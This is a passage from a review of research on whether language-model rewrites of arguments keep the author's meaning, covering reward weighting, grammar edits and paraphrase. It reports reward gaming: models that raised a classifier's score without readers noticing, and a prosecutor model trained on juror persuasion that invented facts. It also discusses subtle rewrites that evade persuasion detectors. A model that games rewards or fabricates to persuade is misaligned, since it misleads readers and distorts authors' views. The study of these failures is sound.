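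Most of these tests present a sentence on its own, but a reply in a discussion depends on what came before. In one example from *Don't Take This Out of Context!* (Yerukola, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), someone had praised a Bond film and insulted its theme song, and the reply included "For the latter, not the former." A model that saw only the reply rewrote this as "Not you, but someone else." People judged that rewrites made with the context kept the intended meaning better, even though those rewrites often added details. Measures that ignored the context correlated weakly with people's judgements of how well a rewrite fitted the conversation (0.09 for word overlap and 0.23 for semantic similarity).

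### Who should decide

The author is the obvious person to ask whether a rewrite keeps their meaning, because they know what they meant and will have to defend the result. They can also say that the rewrite expresses their view better than their own draft did, which is hard for anyone else to contradict. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers gave this reason in 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI version.

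But a writer's approval is poor evidence that readers will see the same opinion. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues tested warnings such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it to their own. Writers know what they meant, so they may read it into a sentence that says something slightly different. They may also accept other changes because they like sounding clearer.

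One reason to have readers check a rewrite is that an argument is meant to influence what they think. If a rewrite makes the public think someone wants every reactor closed, it doesn't help much that the author read it differently. Readers are also the only people who can show what a text suggests about its writer. The fair way to ask them is to show the original to one group and the rewrite to another, without telling either group which version it has, and compare their answers. This takes many readers, because individuals differ, and it can miss an error that doesn't affect the overall impression, such as a wrong date.

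An outside judge, human or model, can compare the original with the rewrite and quickly spot an error such as a wrong date. The judge has no stake in the result and can apply the same standard to thousands of rewrites. However, judges may not know what the author meant by an ambiguous sentence, and their verdicts depend on the wording of the question they are asked.

Outside judges, blind readers and the author are each best at checking different things. Outside judges should check reasons and facts, and blind readers should check strength and tone when the stakes are high enough to justify it. The author should be able to veto anything published under their name, but their approval shouldn't excuse a failed check they weren't told about.

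### A checking procedure

1. Before rewriting, write down the conclusion (even if the text leaves it unstated), each reason, every number and name, and every word that limits or strengthens a claim. Note what may change.
2. Measure how much of the wording changed. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording text, pairs its verdicts on meaning with edit distance for this reason, since a near-copy passes almost any test of meaning.
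3. Compare numbers, names, dates, negations and hedges item by item. Software can do much of this. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), automatic counts of 14 word and punctuation patterns matched a person's judgements 97% of the time. A person should still check what each number refers to.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the original state the rewrite's conclusion and reasons, and compare them with the list from step 1. This catches a reversed stance and a swapped reason.
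5. Test entailment in both directions, sentence by sentence, with the conclusion written out and any earlier messages included. Treat a failure as a place to look, not as proof of an error.
6. Ask separately which version sounds more certain, hiding which is the original and repeating the question with the order reversed.
7. If the text will reach many people, show the two versions to separate groups of readers, and ask what the writer wants and how strongly they believe it.
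8. Show the author a list of the changes in meaning next to the finished text, and let them accept or reject each one.

Repeating the checks after each round of rewriting, against the author's original rather than the previous draft, can catch changes that build up over several rounds. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five.

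## Rewriting an argument for more effect while holding its meaning

A rewriting system can use a check on meaning to choose between drafts. Developers can also build the check into training, so that a model gets a lower reward when it strays from the original. The simplest approach is to tell the model to keep the meaning. Researchers have tried all three on arguments since 2021, and each time some of the meaning was lost. They used ratings or software to judge the rewrites' effect, and none of them measured whether a rewrite changed anyone's mind.

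### Choosing the most faithful draft

In *ENTRUST*, Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan (2021) tried to make arguments sound more trustworthy by replacing just a few partisan or frightening words in each sentence with others that refer to the same thing. To show how much such choices can matter, they cite a survey in which only 20% of Americans supported more spending on "welfare", while 65% thought the government spent too little on "assistance to the poor".

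A model can learn this from pairs of sentences that differ in connotation but not in denotation. Few such pairs exist, so the researchers made their own by altering real sentences:

1. They took 301,166 sentences from ChangeMyView that a classifier had labelled as premises.
2. They looked up the words in a dictionary of emotional associations, which links "resources", for example, to joy and trust.
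3. They hid those words and had a language model guess what would fit each gap, keeping only guesses with a different emotional association. "Resources" became "tools", which is neutral.
4. They trained BART to turn the altered sentence back into the original.

Training in this direction teaches BART to produce sentences people wrote, and the clumsy ones appear only in its input. But a guessed word only had to fit the gap, and nothing at this stage checked whether it meant the same as the hidden word. In one sentence, "prepare" became "plan", which is close enough, but "real" became "your". Some of the pairs therefore taught BART to change a sentence's meaning.

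Two additions to the input give the user some control. A control code like the one Schiller and colleagues used lists the emotions of the original words, and markers show which words to replace. To rewrite a new argument, the user sets the code to "trust" and marks the partisan or frightening words.

BART still made bad substitutions. In a claim that some country was much better at "soft power" than Nazi Germany or the USSR, it replaced that phrase with "military strength". Soft power is influence through culture and diplomacy, so the new phrase meant nearly the opposite. To catch such errors, Chakrabarty and colleagues had BART write several drafts, varying how freely it chose words. An entailment model scored each draft against the original, and the system kept the highest-scoring one. With this filter, "soft power" became "diplomatic communication".

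The test set had 100 sentences with partisan phrases and 50 that appealed to fear or prejudice. Crowd workers rated the rewrites from 1 to 5, judging trustworthiness only for the partisan sentences and fear only for the others.

| Version | Meaning kept | Trustworthiness | Fear (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | – | 3.24 | 3.36 |
| BART without markers or filter | 2.56 | 2.60 | 3.01 |
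| BART with markers only | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.58 |
| BART with markers and filter | 3.30 | 3.52 | 2.39 |
| Human experts | 3.63 | 3.71 | 2.59 |

The filter closed about half of the remaining gap in meaning preservation between BART and the experts. It also made BART's rewrites seem more trustworthy than the originals, when before they had seemed less so. However, raters had instructions to lower a rewrite's trustworthiness score if it changed the meaning, so the two scores partly measure the same improvement.

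The filter has no minimum standard, so it picks the best draft even if every draft is wrong. Human raters can also miss a change in meaning. One test sentence urged a politician to use his influence "to defend the life of an Australian citizen". The full system changed "defend" to "vindicate", which suggests clearing someone's name instead of keeping them alive, yet raters gave the rewrite 4.7 out of 5 for meaning. In another case, the system changed the government's "targeted killing" of people linked to terrorism to "extrajudicial execution". The new phrase may describe the same events, but it is the term the policy's critics use, so it is hard to call it less partisan.

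The same approach can select for other properties, such as an unchanged strength of stance. It works best for small changes of wording, because when a rewrite reorganises a whole paragraph, an entailment model has much more to compare and a user can't mark in advance every word that will change.

### Rewarding two things at once

In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) rewrote whole arguments to make them appropriate. They treat appropriateness as the minimum an argument needs to be worth considering in a debate. An argument can be inappropriate because it is abusive or manipulative, doesn't take the issue seriously, or is too muddled to follow.

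They started with a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions and prompted it to make each argument more appropriate with minimal changes. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on arguments that a classifier had labelled inappropriate. Each rewrite earned a reward $r$, a weighted average of two scores:

$$r = \alpha \times \text{sim} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{app}$$

Here "sim" is the rewrite's similarity to the original, measured by BERTScore, and "app" is a classifier's score for its appropriateness. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much similarity counts. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.8 and an appropriateness of 0.4 scores 0.60 overall, while one with a similarity of 0.4 and an appropriateness of 0.9 scores 0.65. The model will learn to write more like the second, even though it is only half as similar to the original by this measure.

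A further term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point:

$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{start}}}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model in training gives to the rewrite, and the denominator is the probability the starting model gave it. Ziegenbein and colleagues set $\beta$ to about 0.0019. If training has doubled the probability of every token in a 100-token rewrite, the logarithm is about 69 and the penalty is about 0.13. The penalty discourages odd text that gets high scores from the two scoring tools. It does not protect the author's meaning, because it does not compare the rewrite with the original. A rewrite that reverses the argument gets no penalty if the starting model was equally likely to write it.

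The researchers trained four versions with different weights and tested them on 225 inappropriate arguments. They also hired five people to rewrite the same arguments. The last three columns below come from applying the reward formula to the published averages.

| Version | Appropriateness | Similarity | Total, α = 0.4 | Total, α = 0.5 | Total, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness only | 0.960 | 0.253 | 0.677 | 0.607 | 0.536 |
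| Appropriateness weighted more | 0.933 | 0.359 | 0.703 | 0.646 | 0.589 |
| Equal weights | 0.827 | 0.471 | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.613 |
| Similarity weighted more | 0.373 | 0.808 | 0.547 | 0.591 | 0.634 |
| Starting model | 0.621 | 0.620 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Human rewrites | 0.773 | 0.391 | 0.620 | 0.582 | 0.544 |
| Original left unchanged | 0 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.600 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.4, for example, the version that weighted appropriateness more gets 0.4 × 0.359 + 0.6 × 0.933 = 0.703, the highest total in that column. The highest total is 0.649 at 0.5 and 0.634 at 0.6, each from a different version. These totals are approximate because they use the share of arguments whose label changed from inappropriate to appropriate, while the reward used the classifier's score on each rewrite.

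Training produced the behaviour that was rewarded, but a small change in the weight has a large effect on the results. When the weight on similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.6, similarity rises from 0.471 to 0.808 and appropriateness falls by more than half. At 0.6, an unchanged argument would receive a reward of 0.600, more than either of the versions that favoured appropriateness. At 0.5, the rewards for the top two versions differ by only 0.003, although one keeps noticeably less of the original. A developer can't tell from the weight alone how much meaning the model will keep, and has to read the output.

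The paper lists $\alpha$ values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, and gives 1 to the appropriateness-only version, but in its formula an $\alpha$ of 1 would reward similarity alone. The list makes sense if $\alpha$ is the weight on appropriateness, so either the formula or the list probably has the weights reversed.

### The judges preferred the least faithful rewrites

Five people rated each rewrite from 1 to 5. In a separate task, judges compared rewrites in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to rank all six versions of each argument.

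| Version | Appropriateness | Meaning kept | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness only | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Appropriateness weighted more | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Human rewrites | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |
| Equal weights | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Starting model | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| Similarity weighted more | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |

The judges gave the best rank to the version that kept the least of the original meaning and the worst rank to the version that kept the most. They could see what had been lost, because they had the original argument, and their guidelines listed keeping its meaning as one mark of a good rewrite. But the guidelines also asked them to act as moderators and choose the text better suited to a debate, and a moderator has good reason to care more about civility than about what one participant meant. Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that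 the arguments' writers, who took no part in the judging, might have chosen differently.

The human ratings also cast doubt on the automatic scores. Training with equal weights raised the share of rewrites the classifier labeled appropriate from 62% to 83%, but people rated that version slightly less appropriate than the starting model (3.15 against 3.22) and much less faithful (3.38 against 4.17). The model may have learned to raise the classifier's scores through changes that readers didn't notice or care about.

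Some judges complained that a rewrite had reversed or neutralised the author's stance, sometimes by changing a single word and sometimes by adding the other side's arguments. The paper describes these cases as rare and most relevant to short arguments. But it prints rewrites of five randomly chosen arguments, and on a plain reading the appropriateness-only version abandons the author's position in three of them. One author wanted George W. Bush and Tony Blair tried for war crimes, but the rewrite praised international cooperation and didn't call for a trial.

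The version that merely gave appropriateness more weight could also change an argument's meaning. One writer, in an angry and badly spelled post, argued that a fetus is a living being and that women who are raped should give the child up for adoption. The rewrite still described a fetus as a living organism, but its conclusion was that "every woman has the right to make this decision for herself". Another writer preferred television to books because it has live news. The rewrite was instead an argument that computers are more versatile than televisions.

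These models are small and old, and a current chatbot would rarely make such crude mistakes. The problem with the reward is more general. It adds two scores, so a large enough gain in one can offset a loss in the other.

### Approving one edit at a time

Two years later, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, made it harder to trade meaning for appropriateness. Their model suggests separate edits that a writer can accept or reject individually. Each edit must pass three automatic checks. The new sentence must be similar enough to the old one and at least as fluent, and the pattern of added and deleted words must look like a human editor's. The reward combines the share of edits that pass with the appropriateness of the argument after applying only those edits. An edit that fails the similarity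 check therefore adds nothing to the reward, even if it makes the argument more polite.

In a new test on the 225 arguments, 91.5% of this model's edits passed the similarity check, compared with 57.0% for the 2024 version with equal weights. However, this model made 42% of the arguments appropriate, compared with 55% for the 2024 version. Much of the improvement in similarity came from a better starting model, since 82.3% of Llama 3.1's edits passed before any of this training. Human raters also gave the trained and untrained Llama's edits close scores for similarity (4.41 and 4.29 out of 5), but gave the 2024 version's edits only 3.13.

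Even without special training, GPT-5 did better than the small model trained for the task. Given the same prompt, it passed the similarity check 93.5% of the time and made 62% of arguments appropriate. For someone with access to a strong model, a good prompt and a separate check are probably more useful than a specially trained small model.

The similarity check compares embeddings, and its threshold is low enough to let through 99% of the edits in a large collection of human revisions. It would probably accept an edit that reverses the meaning, such as deleting "not" from the nuclear sentence.

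The similarity check is also applied to one edit at a time, so small changes can add up. Ziegenbein and colleagues fed the model its own output for 11 rounds. The share of individual edits that passed the check fell by only 7 percentage points, but the whole argument's similarity to the original, measured by BERTScore, fell from 0.74 to about 0.50. The share of appropriate arguments rose from 42% to about 66%.

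Three judges then compared four versions of each of 100 arguments for overall quality. They ranked the eleventh-round version first for 82 arguments and the first-round version first for 9. This repeats the 2024 result with a better model. Texts that have moved away from the author's original rank higher on quality, so optimizing a system for such rankings will move its rewrites further from the original.

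### Rewarding persuasion itself

An appropriate argument isn't necessarily persuasive. An angry argument can win over readers who share the anger, and a courteous one can be too bland to move anyone. Some researchers reward models directly for persuasion, but they train them to hold conversations, not to rewrite someone's argument.

*ToMAP* (2025) rewards a model for how far a simulated listener's agreement shifts after each of its turns, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also rewards the change in a simulated listener's belief at each turn, because rewarding the level of belief would give the model credit for listeners who already agreed. *PersuaRL* (2026), a system for insurance sales conversations, uses a language model to judge persuasiveness and also scores each reply's semantic similarity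 to the conversation so far, to keep the reply on topic. None of these systems rewrites an author's text, so their rewards don't measure whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning.

The nearest equivalent is a list of evidence that the model must not go beyond. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence for each case, and another played a juror who reported the probability of convicting. The prosecutor sent three messages, and its reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

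Training worked very well by that measure. With a juror who started at 0.1, it increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion weights and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. But the number of invented claims also grew, from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a man killed during a ghost scare, the prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night, which the evidence did not establish.

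The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misconduct in the prosecutor's messages, such as false information, misrepresentation or threats. This penalty was heavy, since three kinds would subtract 0.9, more than the average gain in the juror's belief. It cut the average number of kinds of misconduct by more than half, but the juror's shift grew by only about 27%, whereas without the penalty it had grown by 76% for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger one. Coercive tactics fell more than distortions of the facts, possibly because the penalty depended only on whether a kind of misconduct appeared, so inventing more facts after the first did not increase it.

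Wei and colleagues trained the models to recognise invented claims almost perfectly, but the models still used about as many kinds of misconduct as before. This suggests that a model that can spot a distortion when asked may still introduce one when rewriting an argument to be more persuasive.

All of this happened between language models, and a simulated juror may be easier to fool than a real one. But the incentive would be the same in rewriting. If a model were rewarded only for persuading readers, adding a fact the author never claimed would often be the quickest way to increase its reward. The addition would barely lower a similarity score like BERTScore.

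### Writing for readers on the other side

Most people who want a more effective argument will simply ask a chatbot for one. El Baff, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models*, tested this for American readers whose politics differ from the writer's. They define success for a rewrite $\tilde{a}$ of an argument $a$ by two conditions:

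$$E(\tilde{a}) > E(a) \quad\text{and}\quad S(a,\tilde{a}) \geq \tau$$

The rewrite must be more effective than the original for the intended readers, and its similarity to the original must reach a threshold $\tau$. This defines the task better than a weighted sum, which could let extra effect make up for similarity below the threshold. In their results, however, the researchers report typical similarities and don't apply a cutoff.

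Their arguments came from debate.org, where voters recorded which side they agreed with before and after each debate. An argument counted as ineffective if a voter with a different ideology disagreed with the debater both times. Voters rarely switched to the debater's side. At least one voter did so in 2.6% of the debates with conservative voters and non-conservative debaters, and the figure for liberal voters was 3.6%.

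ChatGPT and a small Llama 2 model rewrote 500 ineffective arguments for each group of readers. Some prompts asked only for an effective argument. Others also named the readers' ideology, or told the model to change only the style, to maintain the content or not to change the stance. In some tests, the model also saw an argument that had persuaded such readers. In others, the researchers adjusted Llama's internal activity by adding the average difference between its activity on effective and ineffective arguments.

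An example the paper uses to illustrate the task shows how hard it is to change only the style. An opponent of abortion wrote that "u are taking away an unborns life", which became "the termination of a potential life" in the version for liberal readers. The grammar is better, but the word "potential" removes the writer's claim that the unborn child is already alive, which is the point on which the two sides disagree.

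To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, the researchers first compared the embeddings of each argument and its rewrite. The median similarity was between 0.81 and 0.91, depending on the model and prompt. Five volunteers, three liberal and two conservative, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the rewrites of 100 arguments kept their meaning.

| Readers | Version | Effectiveness | Clarity | Consistency with original |
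|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Original | 2.20 | 2.31 | – |
| Conservatives | Llama 2 | 3.69 | 3.70 | 3.66 |
| Conservatives | ChatGPT | 3.36 | 3.43 | 3.38 |
| Liberals | Original | 2.49 | 2.79 | – |
| Liberals | Llama 2 | 3.32 | 3.53 | 2.97 |
| Liberals | ChatGPT | 3.51 | 3.68 | 3.80 |

On this scale, 3 means a rewrite keeps the essence of the argument with minor deviations, and 4 means it keeps most of the essence. The volunteers rated none of the four sets of rewrites as high as 4. Language models gave higher scores. Mixtral, acting as a liberal reader, gave Llama's rewrites for liberals 4.11 for consistency, while the volunteers gave them 2.97. The volunteers agreed only slightly with each other about consistency, so the exact figures don't mean much.

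ChatGPT's rewrites for liberals were the most consistent, and their prompt was the only one of the four with every instruction, including the one about stance. The full instructions may have helped, but the four sets of rewrites also differed in model, method and readers, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

It's also unclear whether writing for a particular ideology helped. Clarity improved nearly as much as effectiveness in every case, and many of the originals were badly written, so readers may just have preferred clearer writing. The human test didn't compare the rewrites with versions that only had their spelling and grammar corrected. El Baff and colleagues define an effective argument as one that changes a reader's stance, but the volunteers didn't report their own position on each issue before and after reading, so the test measured only perceived persuasiveness.

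An automatic classifier trained on the debate votes produced different results. It rated the rewrites slightly more effective than the originals for liberals, but no better and often slightly worse for conservatives. The classifier was weak, with an F1 of 0.6, and the researchers give more weight to the human judgments. But it was trained on recorded changes of mind, so the disagreement is a reason for caution about both results.

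### Making persuasion stronger or subtler

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, used prompts on a much larger scale. Their collection, Persuaficial, has about 65,000 texts in six languages, based on news articles, posts by diplomats and officials, and ChangeMyView discussions. Four models produced four versions of each persuasive passage:

- a paraphrase with the same level of persuasion
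- a rewrite with subtler persuasion that is harder to detect
- a rewrite with a stronger persuasive effect
- a new persuasive text based only on a one-sentence summary of the passage.

The prompts for both rewrites required the content and meaning to stay the same. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English texts and approved 88.2% on all three criteria: factual accuracy, the presence of persuasion and adherence to the prompt. They approved 97.7% on the criteria related to persuasion alone. Most of the failures were therefore factual, though the researchers describe most of the factual errors as minor.

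This is the largest check of meaning in any of these prompting experiments, but annotators were instructed to mark a text invalid on meaning only if it distorted facts. A rewrite that changed "nuclear power should not be expanded" to "nuclear power must never be expanded" would probably pass, because it distorts no fact. The published figure also combines all four versions, including the new texts, which annotators compared only with the summary, so it doesn't show whether stronger rewrites distorted more than paraphrases did.

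A comparison of the texts' language suggests that the strength of the claims did change. The stronger rewrites used more comparatives and superlatives, such as "more", "best" and "worst", than the human originals. The subtler rewrites used "might" more often and put more of the text into plain statements. The prompts may have been impossible to follow, because a text can't always be made more forceful without changing how much it claims.

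Modzelewski and colleagues built the collection to test whether software can recognise persuasion written by AI. Four language models classified texts as persuasive or non-persuasive. Their F1 scores were on average 5% higher on the stronger rewrites than on human writing, and 20% lower on the subtler rewrites. Paraphrasing made almost no difference. News text was hardest, with GPT-4.1 Mini's score falling from 0.74 on the originals to 0.40 on the subtler rewrites.

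Those figures could mean that a model can hide persuasion from a detector without weakening it, which would be useful to propagandists. Or the subtle versions may be harder to recognise as persuasion because they are less persuasive. The annotators' judgements can't settle this, since they covered only whether a text contained any persuasion at all. Researchers would have to show the original and subtle versions to different readers and measure how far each group's views moved.

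## What models change when asked only to improve or correct

The prompts behind Persuaficial called for stronger or subtler persuasion, so the researchers wanted the texts to change. But many writers only want a finished argument improved, paraphrased or corrected for grammar. They have not asked for any change to its reasons, stance or certainty.

### The same drafts revised by students and by models

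To detect such changes, it helps to know how authors would have revised their own text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used a collection of essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In it, 86 university students had each drafted an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on every draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, both with and without the expert's comments. They used five instructions:

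- **General:** revise the essay.
- **Minimal:** rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count.
- **Grammar:** revise the essay for grammar.
- **Completion:** treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay.
- **Expansion:** add more detail and depth.

The label "minimal" is misleading. Abdulhai and colleagues describe minimal edits as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt they print is for a rewrite and doesn't mention corrections. Completion and expansion require new material, so only the grammar prompt really tests whether a model can leave an argument unchanged.

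The general prompt, the one closest to "improve this", produced much larger changes than the students had made.

| Measure | Students' revisions | Models' general revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence in word use | About 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.476 on average for Claude Haiku |
| Pronouns | Usually changed by under 5% | Down 40% to 60% |
| Adjectives | Usually changed by under 5% | Up 57% to 90% |
| Positive words | Usually changed by under 5% | Up 37% to 54% |
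| Negative words | Usually changed by under 5% | Up 24% to 38% |

The first row is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ are the shares of each text taken up by the word $w$, and $M(w)$ is the average of the two, then

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

In this form, the divergence is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and 1 when they have no words in common. Deleting "not" from the nuclear sentence gives a divergence of only 0.03, while the faithful rewrite about reactors and millennia gives 0.87. So the first row shows that the models replaced much of the students' vocabulary, but not whether they kept the argument. Claude Haiku replaced even more words under the "minimal" prompt (0.570), as one might expect from a request to rewrite. GPT-5-mini diverged most, with many essays above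 0.7.

The loss of pronouns matters more for meaning, because an author's reason is sometimes a personal experience, and an edit that removes the first person can also remove that reason.

The increase in emotional words is harder to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues write in their introduction that positive and negative sentiment roughly doubled, but the increases in their results are much smaller. They counted words that a dictionary associates with emotions. Some of those words are quite dry, so an essay can gain many of them without sounding more emotional to a reader.

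Abdulhai and colleagues also computed an embedding of each draft, plotted them on a two-dimensional map and measured how far each revision moved. The students' revisions moved short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved further, mostly in the same direction, into a part of the map that held no human essay. With one embedding model, the "minimal" prompt produced shifts of 0.225 to 0.347, depending on the language model and whether it had the expert's comments. Grammar edits produced shifts of only 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5-mini.

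The expert's comments account for much of the shift from grammar edits. Measured with a second embedding model, GPT-5-mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.042 when it had the comments and by 0.013 when it didn't. For Gemini, the figures were 0.033 and 0.012. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so they gave the model reasons to change the argument even though it was told to fix the grammar. Someone who wants only their grammar corrected should probably leave other feedback out of the prompt.

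### A grammar edit that reversed a premise

A model can make serious errors even when the average shift is small. One student concluded that the country was "perhaps" unready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Given the grammar prompt, Claude Haiku reversed the premise to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

The edit replaced both nouns with near-synonyms and swapped their positions, but left "do not outweigh" between them. The original premise was that the perks are no greater than the cons, which is a reason to wait. The edited premise is that the cons are no greater than the perks, which is a reason to go ahead. The conclusion is still that America is not ready, so the premise now counts against it.

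The edit also removed "perhaps", which makes the writer sound more certain. It added that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". This addition assumes the advantages are real and turns doubt about the cars into a question of timing, so the writer sounds less opposed to them.

A third change is to the student's prediction that the transition to self-driving cars would cause "lingering tension". In the edited version, the tension lasts until production costs fall, but the student's two sentences don't mention costs. The idea may have come from elsewhere in the essay or from the expert's comments. Neither original sentence contained a grammatical error, so a strict grammar edit would have left both alone.

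Several of the usual checks would miss the reversed premise. A stance classifier would still label the essay as opposing self-driving cars for now, and a list of aspects would still include benefits and drawbacks. An entailment test should catch the reversal, and a reader who checked whether the premise supports the conclusion would too.

GPT-5-mini's general edit of another essay kept the student's stance, but with a less obvious loss. The student had given both sides, including the objections that self-driving cars would hurt other industries and that some situations are beyond the technology, and granted that both sides had valid points before coming down in favour. The revision reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation, which makes the student appear to have considered less. It also called continued investment and deployment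 "the responsible course", a recommendation that the student's paragraph did not make.

Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they support this with examples rather than a count. The examples show that a model given a grammar prompt can reverse an essay's premise, but not how often this happens.

### Does a shift in embeddings mean a change in meaning?

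Without a count, the main evidence for a general change in meaning is the embeddings. Abdulhai and colleagues treat distance on their map as a difference in meaning. This is partly reasonable, because embeddings reflect what a text is about, and an essay that switched from discussing safety to discussing cost would move on the map.

But embeddings also reflect style. The models made nearly every essay more formal and less personal, with fewer pronouns and more adjectives. This change in style alone could move the essays in the same direction, even if each kept its own argument. The map may exaggerate this shift, because it keeps only the two directions in which the texts differ most. If the models' drafts helped determine those directions, one of them may largely represent the difference between human and machine prose.

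Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, support the stylistic reading. Across more than 880,000 texts, they found that models kept the core content when polishing or rewriting but made writing styles more alike. Variation in writing complexity between texts fell by 21% to 50%. But keeping the "core content" is a looser standard than an argument needs. The essay with the reversed premise kept its topic, verdict and most of its vocabulary, so it might well meet that standard.

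Embeddings can also miss a change in meaning, as the earlier tests with negations and planted errors showed, and they may barely change when perks and cons are swapped. A large shift in the embedding is therefore a reason to read the text closely, but the argument may have changed even if the shift is small.

The comparison with the students has a similar weakness. Their revisions moved less, but perhaps only because revising is hard work and they did little of it. Students were also free to change their minds, which would not count as distortion. Their revisions show how much authors typically change, which may differ from how much change they would accept.

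In a better test, readers would list the conclusion, reasons and hedges in each draft and its revision without knowing who had revised it. This would distinguish changes in style from changes in argument, and it is practical with 86 essays.

### Shorter texts with merged premises

Huber and Niklaus (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *CLEAR*. They prompted models to improve arguments and found that the texts became more focused but kept their meaning. Their corpora included the same 86 first drafts, all the later drafts of those essays, 402 other student essays, and 89 very short arguments in English and German.

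CLEAR is a set of 57 automatic measures: 14 of words, 15 of sentence structure, 22 of meaning, two of persuasiveness and coherence, and four that count the parts of an argument. Huber and Niklaus tried six models with five prompting methods, but dropped two of the models because their output was barely legible. They concentrated on the strongest, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and gave it three examples of human revisions before each task.

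The models usually made essays shorter, by about 5% to 37% on average depending on the collection, while using longer words. But they made the very short arguments about 40% longer. Llama shortened essays mostly by merging sentences. In an average first draft of 25 sentences, it merged sentences 5.5 times, added 0.5 sentences and deleted 0.3.

The number of sentences classified as premises fell by about five per first draft, while the number of claims hardly changed. Huber and Niklaus suggest that the premises were merged rather than lost, and the low number of deletions supports this explanation. Merging three premises into one sentence lowers the count by two but keeps all three reasons.

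Merging sentences can still lose some of their meaning. Suppose the nuclear argument had included the sentences "Reactors cost too much. They take too long to build." A model might combine these as "Reactors are slow and costly to build," which mentions both cost and delay but drops the judgement that they are *too* great. CLEAR would record a merge and one premise fewer, just as it would if the merged sentence had kept the full meaning. The software that identified premises in English was also only 77% accurate.

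The finding that meaning didn't change rests on 22 measures, none of which checks whether a rewrite makes the same claims as the original. They cover such things as sentiment, grammar, repetition and how deeply the parts of a text are nested, so an essay could switch sides and score the same on all of them. Huber and Niklaus acknowledge that their analysis leaves out most questions of content. They did compare ten of Llama's rewrites from each collection with the originals, and found that when an author had cited references, the model sometimes changed the content by adding invented ones.

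The two studies also disagree about tone. Huber and Niklaus found that average sentiment in English fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Abdulhai and colleagues found that positive and negative words both increased, with a larger increase in positive ones. Part of the difference may come from the measures, because average sentiment can stay the same when both kinds of words increase. The studies also used different models and prompts. Their results don't support a general claim that models make arguments more positive.

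The results for text quality resemble those for appropriateness. Models acting as judges gave the rewrites higher marks for persuasiveness and coherence in almost every case. Huber and Niklaus compared 20 originals from each collection with their rewrites, without knowing which was which, and preferred the rewrite 79% of the time, though they agreed on only 66% of the texts. Neither evaluation tested whether the original author would have recognised the rewritten argument as their own.

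### Paraphrases that sound less persuasive

Paraphrasing a text should change it less than improving it, since the user wants only different words. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) measures how asking a model to paraphrase a text affects its persuasive language, meaning a style of writing that aims to influence the reader, whether or not it succeeds.

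They first built Persuasive-Pairs, a dataset of 2,697 pairs of short texts. One text in each pair came from a news article, a headline, a ChangeMyView thread, a conversation about donating to charity or a US presidential debate. The other was a rewrite by a model prompted to make the text sound either more or less persuasive. Three people judged which text in each pair used more persuasive language and whether the difference was marginal, moderate or heavy. Their answers became scores of 1, 2 or 3, with a plus or minus sign to show which text they chose.

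Pauli and colleagues trained a model to predict the average score, and its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.85. They then used it to compare 200 new texts with paraphrases by five models, which were prompted only to paraphrase, with no mention of persuasion. On average, each model's paraphrases scored as less persuasive than the originals. People who judged a batch of Llama 3's paraphrases put the difference at 1.13 in favour of the originals, a little more than marginal.

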